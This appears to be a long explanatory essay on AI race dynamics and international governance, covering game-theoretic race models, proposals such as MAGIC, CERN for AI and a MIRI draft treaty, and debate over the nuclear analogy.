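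A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They begin with teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team may not know its own capability because it knows what resources it has but not how hard AI is to build.

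1. With *n* equally uncertain teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.
2. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. This costs it ε/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

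More teams make the race more dangerous because a team in a crowded field will probably lose, so it expects to suffer from its own recklessness less often, while the advantage of moving ahead stays the same. More enmity also makes the race more dangerous, because it raises the value of beating a rival. A higher μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

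The result changes if all the teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It could then expect at most *s* − Δ, whereas by staying behind it expects *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety enough to overtake. When the two are nearly equal in capability, the leader therefore takes almost no precautions. Teams that know nothing can't react to a close rival in this way.

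The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and capability varies twice as much as safety (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If five ignorant teams halved their enmity, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging teams and setting up joint projects, all forms of collective action. Both main findings have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity and μ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

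*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to Bostrom's idea of sharing enormous profits. A team that will receive part of a rival's winnings has less reason to mind losing, so the clause has an effect like reducing enmity. In the model, companies benefit from agreeing to the clause in a wide range of situations, and they agree more readily when the race is more dangerous.

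The result about knowledge counts against inspection, since inspectors would tell rivals more about one another. But it depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how much a lead improves the odds of winning. They find that states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or abandon caution if they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, unless a small lead is very likely to bring victory. A case against inspection on these grounds would therefore need evidence that a small lead in AI development is very likely to be decisive.

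### A game with two laboratories

A smaller game with invented numbers makes it easier to see who bears the risk. Two laboratories are developing the same system, and each can be careful or fast. The winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, neither laboratory earns anything and each loses *L*.

If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 10%. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 20%. Their expected payoffs are then:

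- both careful: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02*L*, or 49 − 0.02*L* each
- one fast: 0.9 × 90 − 0.1*L*, or 81 − 0.1*L*, for the fast laboratory, and 9 − 0.1*L* for the careful one
- both fast: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2*L*, or 40 − 0.2*L* each

At *L* = 100 the figures are as follows, with laboratory A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 47, 47 | −1, 71 |
| **A is fast** | 71, −1 | 20, 20 |

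Laboratory A does better by being fast whether B is careful (71 against 47) or fast (20 against −1). *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that one choice "strictly dominates" another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 20, although each would have got 47 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither laboratory has to be malicious or mistaken about the danger for this to happen, and neither can reach the better outcome by being careful alone.

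When *L* is below 310, each laboratory does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Between 310 and 400, each does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down. Above 400, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so the laboratories need no regulator to make them careful. This is the best argument for leaving them alone, but it holds only if each expects a loss more than four times as large as the prize.

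The table does not include outsiders' losses. Suppose everyone else would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. When one of two careful laboratories switches to fast, it gains 24, its rival loses 48, and the expected loss to outsiders rises from 200 to 1,000. The laboratories would make the same choices even if outsiders stood to lose a million. A company can't lose much more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe would harm. Managers may well care about those people, or about their own survival, and to that extent *L* is larger than the company's financial loss.

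An authority could change the choice with a fine. At *L* = 100, a laboratory gains at most 24 by being fast, so a fine of more than 24 would be enough if every offender were caught. If inspectors caught only three in ten, the fine would have to exceed 80. The authority also couldn't collect the fine from a laboratory in a country that had refused to join.

The two laboratories might instead agree between themselves to be careful. Outsiders would be much better off than in a careless race, but the remaining 2% risk would still leave them with an expected loss of 200, while the laboratories together would expect to gain only 94. Outsiders would prefer this careful race to no race only if success were worth more than about 204 to them. For a technology that might cure diseases, it could be worth far more. But under an agreement among developers, nobody else gets to make that judgement, which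 is a reason to include governments or the public as well as companies in any collective body.

### When rules or safety research backfire

*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues, examines when safety precautions are worth the delay. In the model, teams race through a series of development rounds. In each round, a team either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. Teams share the income from AI products in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and lose its share for that round. The first team to finish wins a large prize. Teams try different strategies and tend to copy those that earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

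In a short race the prize, *B*, outweighs everything else. Suppose careless teams move *v* times as fast, so the prize is worth *v* times as much to them per round, and let *p* be the chance that a careless team has a disaster and loses everything. On this measure, two careful teams expect *B*/2 each, and two careless ones expect (1 − *p*)*vB*/2 each. Care is therefore better for the pair only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless team always beats a careful one, so against an even mixture of the two types, carelessness has the higher expected value until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*v*).

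If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams tend to become careless even though all would do better by being careful, so a rule that enforced precautions would help. Above 78%, teams tend to become careful without a rule. Below 33%, they skip precautions, which is the right choice by their own reckoning, and a safety rule only delays the benefits. Han's group even found that in some long races, teams take less risk than would be best for them jointly.

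The warning is sound for products whose failure mainly hurts the company that made them, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the careless team. The general pattern survived when Han's group made teams share the damage, but the comparison still leaves out people who are not in the race. No government would accept a 33% chance of a pandemic so that developers could finish sooner. Counting outsiders' losses shrinks the range in which regulation does harm, and if those losses are large enough, the range almost disappears.

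A later paper from the same line of work, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), drops the assumption that all teams influence each other equally. When a few well-connected teams have much more influence than the rest, private and common interests conflict less, and a regulator can affect the whole field by concentrating on those few. Frontier AI today is closer to this case than to one in which all teams have equal influence.

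Safety research can also raise the risk of a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to deploy a risky technology. Each state learns more over time, and in every period it can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger version that it understands less well. A disaster would hurt both. If researchers make the strong version somewhat safer, a state that had been waiting may decide to use it. For example, a state might keep a system in the laboratory because deploying it would carry a 20% chance of disaster. If safety work lowers that chance to 8% and the state then deploys the system, the actual risk rises from zero to 8%. The paper calls this "risk compensation".

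They do not conclude that safety research is a mistake. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always lower the total risk. Bitter enemies reach this point sooner, because they would deploy a dangerous version anyway and better safety gives them little extra encouragement. The problem is greatest between moderate rivals who are still holding back, and they would benefit most from an agreement on when to deploy. Under such an agreement, safety research could lower the risk of each system without leading states to use more of them.

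Stafford and colleagues also find that a capable, hostile rival has the most reason to cut corners when it is somewhat behind, and becomes safer if it catches up. With less hostility, catching up increases the risk. A rival far behind has little chance of winning and may not cut corners at all. Policies meant to keep a competitor behind, such as export controls on chips, could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how large the gap is.

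### Agreements that enforce themselves

Some agreements don't need an authority to punish cheating, because each side would lose by leaving. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one based on an exchange similar to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that is behind promises not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. The leader can stop sharing if the other state breaks its promise. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A state that is almost level presumably has too much to gain by racing, while one that is far behind has little to offer by holding back.

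In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether profit-seeking companies could restrain themselves in the same way. They wrote in September 2026, when several developers were calling for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and public institutions, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the probability of disaster grows with the distance above the threshold.

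Evenly matched companies can keep pace with the threshold, each knowing that if it speeds up, the other will too. If the danger is low, they race instead, and if it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. In between, either is possible, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In that case, a collective body with no power to punish might still help prevent a race by giving each company reason to believe that the other will hold back.

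The model also shows how much danger companies might accept if they considered only profit. Let *k* be the rate at which both companies' profits would grow if both raced. Pacing is better for the pair only if the yearly risk from racing, suitably averaged, exceeds (1 − *g*)*k*. If racing raised profits by about 10% a year and safety advanced at half of full speed, the companies would rather race unless the risk was above roughly 5% a year. Most outsiders would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that they leave out losses to society, and that companies would find it easier to restrain themselves if they took these losses into account.

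Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide a new capability before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. This is the opposite of what Armstrong and his co-authors found about knowledge. Their teams choose once and can't change course when they learn what a rival is doing, whereas in the newer model each company watches the other and can respond to a breach. AI companies train and release models repeatedly, so the newer model seems closer to the present industry. The older one might fit a final sprint to a system that would settle the contest permanently.

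Faster safety research also helps in this model, because companies that pace themselves can then advance sooner without risk. In the model of risk compensation, states choose how much danger to accept, so better safety may lead them to accept more. A pacing agreement would need a clear threshold below which everyone agreed systems were safe, and AI researchers do not yet have one.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

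Researchers have begun to test these ideas on people. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe move advances a player by 1 unit and an unsafe move by 1.5. Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often, which fits Stafford's account of the frustrated competitor. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models playing the same race kept to more extreme policies than people did. These experiments are useful evidence about the temptation to act unsafely, but participants do not risk losing a company, an election or a war.

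The thresholds in the experiment also illustrate why such models are hard to apply to real laboratories. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, two unsafe players are the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, two safe players are also an equilibrium, and above 92.1% they are the only one. Applying these thresholds would require knowing the risk, the value of winning and the speed gained by skipping precautions. AI experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty, so even if a model shows that regulation is needed above some level of risk, no one knows whether the actual risk is above that level.

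Some of the assumptions these models share may be wrong, and better estimates would not fix them. Most of the models assume that safety slows a developer down, but customers also avoid products that fail, and some research makes an AI system both safer and more useful. Many assume the race has a finishing line, though each frontier system so far has led to another race. They also treat a laboratory or a country as a single player, although its engineers, investors and ministers often want different things.

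Most of these models also leave out the regulator. Han's group compares a careless race with a careful one but does not include an agency that would have to make the careless race careful. A real agency would make mistakes, work slowly, and face the lobbying that Sotala and Yampolskiy expected.

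## 2017 to 2026: Designs for an international AI body

Race models mostly represent the regulator as a rule or a fine. Since 2017, researchers, companies and campaigners have tried to design the institution itself: what it could do, who would belong, how members would vote, who would fund it, and what would happen to a state that refused to obey. Few of the designs cover all five questions, and those that don't tend to leave out voting or sanctions, the issues over which the Baruch Plan publicly broke down.

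In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It was meant to do research rather than regulate anyone. Marcus thought university groups were too small to solve the hard problems in AI and companies had too little reason to try. Most later designers were worried about the dangers of AI.

### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

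In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their proposal, published by OpenAI as *Governance of superintelligence*, any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to answer to the agency. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a system. Tracking compute and energy use would help inspectors find the projects. Before there was a treaty, companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law.

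The three also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, an early version of pacing. They did not say who would belong to the agency, how it would make decisions, who would fund it, or how it would punish a state that kept inspectors out. They rejected a ban. According to The Decoder, they thought stopping superintelligence would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An agency that has to find every large project also needs a good deal of surveillance, though developers have less reason to hide if they can get permission.

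Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible bodies.

| Body | Its work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy | Persuading states to join; keeping standards up to date |
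| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and give poorer societies access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 | Useful systems can also do harm; recipients may lack infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and models to study safety | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from those companies |

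Only the governance organisation would have authority over how people develop AI, and Ho and colleagues left open whether it would check compliance at all. They expected monitoring between rival great powers to be very difficult. The commission might make the organisation's work easier by bringing governments closer to agreement about the danger, and the collaborative might help by offering its models to states that accept the rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers nuclear technology. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, did not settle whether the bodies should be new organisations or additions to existing ones.

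Also in 2023, Robert Trager, who has worked on several of the race models, and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would check whether each state's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Aviation already works similarly. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and governments can keep out airlines from countries whose regulators are too weak.

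Certification is meant to stop developers from moving to the country with the laxest rules. It requires less of states than inspection, because foreign officials examine a regulator and need not enter a laboratory, and members can impose the trade penalties without a Security Council vote. But a certificate is only as reliable as the national regulator behind it. The import ban is also hard to target, since AI systems may now have contributed to almost any product, and a strict ban would be close to a general embargo.

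Belfield's proposal relies only on access to chips for enforcement. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Officials would first register every such chip under an identity number, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits. The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments already run. These would begin by testing models together and try inspecting data centres only as a final step. Losing access to imported chips would be a severe penalty for most countries. But it would not deter the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and it would deter China less as Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips themselves.

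### A joint laboratory, with or without a monopoly

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Its members fund it and govern it through a council. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that each member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has one vote, and that the council usually decides by simple majority. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results.

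CERN has no authority over physics research done elsewhere, so an AI body copied exactly from it would have no power to regulate. Such a body could still produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as shared safety tests and tools for auditors. Chatham House doubts that it would own the most capable models. If it did not, it would have to ask companies for access and might learn of problems late. It could also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risks arise.

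In Europe, "CERN for AI" now refers to a more ambitious plan. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants a laboratory that builds frontier models. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, mostly from the European Union and participating countries. Membership would have several tiers, so that other states could join later without seeing sensitive technology. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, CFG asked for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on at most five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

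This plan is meant to keep Europe from depending on foreign suppliers. It may be a good investment, but it would add a competitor to the race, which increases the danger in most of the race models. The label has also caused trouble. According to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, a rival group of European AI researchers preferred a network of institutes and did not want to back one expensive centre while EU money was short.

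A joint laboratory becomes a form of regulation when the same work is banned everywhere else. In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired his government's AI Safety Institute, described such a laboratory in the *Financial Times* and called it an "island". Researchers could try to build the most powerful systems there, in a highly secure facility with no outside connection, but doing so anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell a system only after it had been proven safe and had left the island.

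Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. States would sign a treaty making MAGIC the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Each would order cloud-computing companies on its territory to block any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Members would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would be unaffected.

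The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build stronger models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific results, perhaps new medicines, which all members would share because copying them costs almost nothing. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and sign confidentiality agreements backed by prison sentences. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggested Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

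MAGIC's designers wanted to prevent both the AI race and the discovery of a dangerous ability after a model is finished. Their proposal is weakest on who would be in charge. They gave MAGIC no voting rule and set aside whether states would ever agree to the ban. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, promised "democratic oversight", but the overseers would be governments, and MAGIC's designers named China as a possible founder. Whoever won control of the laboratory would hold the only frontier models, with no rival to notice its mistakes. The consultants of 1946 planned to spread atomic plants among many countries so that seizing one would not be decisive. This would protect AI less well, because a thief who copies a model's weights from any one site has the whole model. MAGIC's designers also conceded that putting safety research in one place could slow it down.

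In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to spread power over AGI without building a new laboratory. One or more companies would develop AGI under a framework set by a government, with stronger corporate governance, and would encourage people and institutions worldwide to buy their shares. Foreign shareholders would then gain from an American company's success, which would reduce what the race models call enmity. Investors would pay for the development, and shareholders would vote in proportion to what they owned. Countries with little money would therefore have little say, and wide ownership would not by itself make anyone slow down.

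### Red lines and the call for a prohibition

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, ten of them Nobel laureates. The list has since grown past 300 and includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation.

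A red line is a flat ban on a use of AI or a kind of system. The campaign wants scientists and diplomats to choose the lines, so it endorses none itself, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples. States might ban letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, or building a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. The campaign presents red lines as the least that rival governments can agree on, since none of them wants a disaster that would cross its borders.

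Some of these lines are easier to apply than others. An inspector can find out whether officers or software control a missile. It is harder to apply the suggested line on systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, because a company would comply with it even while pursuing recursive self-improvement, as long as its managers had approved this in writing.

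The call was for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. In their own timetable, the campaign's organisers hoped only that a UN resolution or a group of willing ministers would have started negotiations by then. They held six workshops in five countries and found that participants kept naming the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement.

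A month after the call, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't design a body to enforce the ban, so it specifies no members, inspectors or penalties. Unlike many bans, the proposed one has a condition for ending it, though somebody would still have to decide when scientists agreed and how to measure the public's support. The idea has since reached legislatures. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. In the same month, one of MAGIC's designers repeated the demand in Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI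 While We Still Can*.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most complete text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work for MIRI, published it in November 2025 to show what a prohibition would involve. They expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to escape human control, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. They want every state to join because they estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

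The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on the computing power used in a training run without permission is aiming at superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
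| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited |

These limits are below existing practice. Among open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power to train as the ban would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep making it possible to train a more capable model with the same computing power.

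The treaty also restricts research for the same reason. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which needs no permission, would achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. States would therefore have to forbid work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers who used to work on forbidden subjects, keep track of where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but unavoidable. These restrictions go much further than the Berg letter, which deferred a few kinds of experiment for less than a year.

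Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the rule would support that limit well. They would pass the lower limit in about a week, so enforcing it would depend mostly on owners' honesty and on informers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

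A technical body under a director-general would run the system, but an executive council would control it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. They would fund the budget and act only by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the council later if its members agreed.

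This arrangement reflects who has the power, and two governments can act faster than a conference of 193. It also brings back the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A state that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns.

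Penalties would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country had signed, and the other members would promise not to treat the attack as a provocation or retaliate. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they think the threat deters best when everybody knows about it. The threat might deter a small state, but neither nuclear power on the council seems likely to keep its promise not to retaliate if the other bombed its data centres.

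A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. This requirement is a response to North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty. It would be difficult to enforce against a country that was leaving in order to use its chips.

The draft has no end date. It suggests that members might lift the ban once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and states had set up a single development project under worldwide monitoring. This might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse, though they think an unregulated superintelligence would concentrate power far more.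 They also concede that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and propose starting with joint declarations, a hotline and advance notice of large training runs. Delay is a particular problem for this design, which limits training but lets people keep running existing models. If developers train a dangerous model before the treaty takes effect, the treaty would need much more intrusive controls on use.

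### Which body should come first

MAGIC and the MIRI draft contain nearly the same parts in a different order. MAGIC would open its laboratory as the ban took effect, while the MIRI draft would allow a joint project only after years of successful research under the ban. Supporters of an inspection agency would let companies continue working under supervision and might never build a joint laboratory.

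In 2026 one of the people who drafted the Red Lines call argued online that a "CERN for AI" laboratory was a distraction. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, had found 14 proposals and three existing projects that used the name for quite different things. The drafter argued that politicians would pay only for a new laboratory that started two or three generations behind the leaders and did little for safety. A useful version would need a pause and a merger of the leading companies, which would be much harder to arrange than a new agency. The drafter therefore proposed that governments agree on red lines first, create an inspectorate next and leave the technical details until later, as the European Union did with its AI law. The drafter was a campaigner for red lines, and assumed that AI safety lacks enforcement more than it lacks research.

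Supporters of a joint laboratory have an answer to part of this. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had already complained in February 2026 about diluted versions of the idea. They wanted a single centre with CERN's independence and long-term public funding. That would clear up the confusion over the name, but it doesn't answer the point about safety, because their main purpose was European sovereignty. The merger is also not quite unthinkable to the people who would have to accept it. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, though he made no offer.

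The consultants of 1946 had a better reply. They thought inspectors would fall behind unless their own organisation did research. An AI agency without its own models would have to rely on companies to tell it what to look for. But it could employ researchers and test other people's models without training frontier systems. That would cost far less and would not add a competitor. On balance, the drafter seems right that inspection should come before a joint laboratory. The drafter also promised to support the laboratory if the leading developers made a credible offer to pause and merge.

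Agreeing on prohibitions first and leaving the inspectorate for later is less safe. Adding to an agreement later worked for the ozone layer, where states signed a general convention in 1985 and added binding limits two years later. But states agreed to prohibit biological weapons in 1972 and still have not created an inspectorate to check compliance.

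## 2023 to 2026: Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Most designs for an international AI body borrow from nuclear history. OpenAI's leaders asked for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MAGIC would hold the kind of monopoly that the consultants of 1946 wanted for their Atomic Development Authority. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others, which include electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty more. Critics reply that the two technologies differ too much for nuclear rules to work.

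### What researchers take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, then checked reference lists for more works. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She excluded works that argued only for extending existing agreements or law to AI weapons and other military uses.

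She sorted the works into four problem areas. Some study the years around the invention of the bomb. Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers can't leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because their ideas will leak and rivals will be close behind. Others cover strategy between hostile states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state would not try to dominate others through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

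Many works propose international institutions and agreements, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The newest works discuss national safety rules and draw on nuclear power stations more than on bombs. One draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it must pay, and requires it to carry insurance.

Hatz's main finding is that these authors take more from the nuclear case than institutions to copy. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, that help them describe exactly how competition over AI differs. They also draw warnings from what failed, and they cite the plans of 1946 to show that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious ideas. None of this requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. The finding is reasonable, but her selection made it likely, since a scholar who saw no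 lessons in the nuclear case was unlikely to write a work that qualified. The plans of 1946 also failed, so they are not evidence that governments will accept such ideas.

### General-purpose software

Nuclear inspectors can find tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a comment for Chatham House, argues that inspectors would have nothing similar to find in AI, because it is software with uses everywhere. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for either activity. It finds no similar separation between peaceful and dangerous uses of AI, because a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a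 neurotoxin.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest, as the consultants of 1946 warned and India's first nuclear test confirmed. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency deals with medicine, farming and law enforcement as well as energy, and that computing is a physical process that needs space and electricity. Still, an inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium knows roughly how dangerous it is, whereas one who finds a large AI model has to test it to learn what it can do, and the tests may miss something.

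The critics disagree about chips. Klyman and Piliero consider them the one helpful similarity, since nobody can build an advanced model without them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), co-written by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that chips are not equivalent to uranium, since smugglers already move them and other countries can learn to make them.

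AI's many uses are a strong objection to a body governing them all, but most of the proposed bodies would govern only frontier development. For everything else, the critics' alternatives seem sensible. AI Frontiers proposes relying on existing institutions, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. That agency decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so an AI regulator that fully copied it would license AI products. Someone can therefore reject the nuclear comparison and still want strict control.

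### Private companies

The American government owned the Manhattan Project, whereas companies dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They argue that heavy investment gives companies a strong incentive to look for loopholes in government controls.

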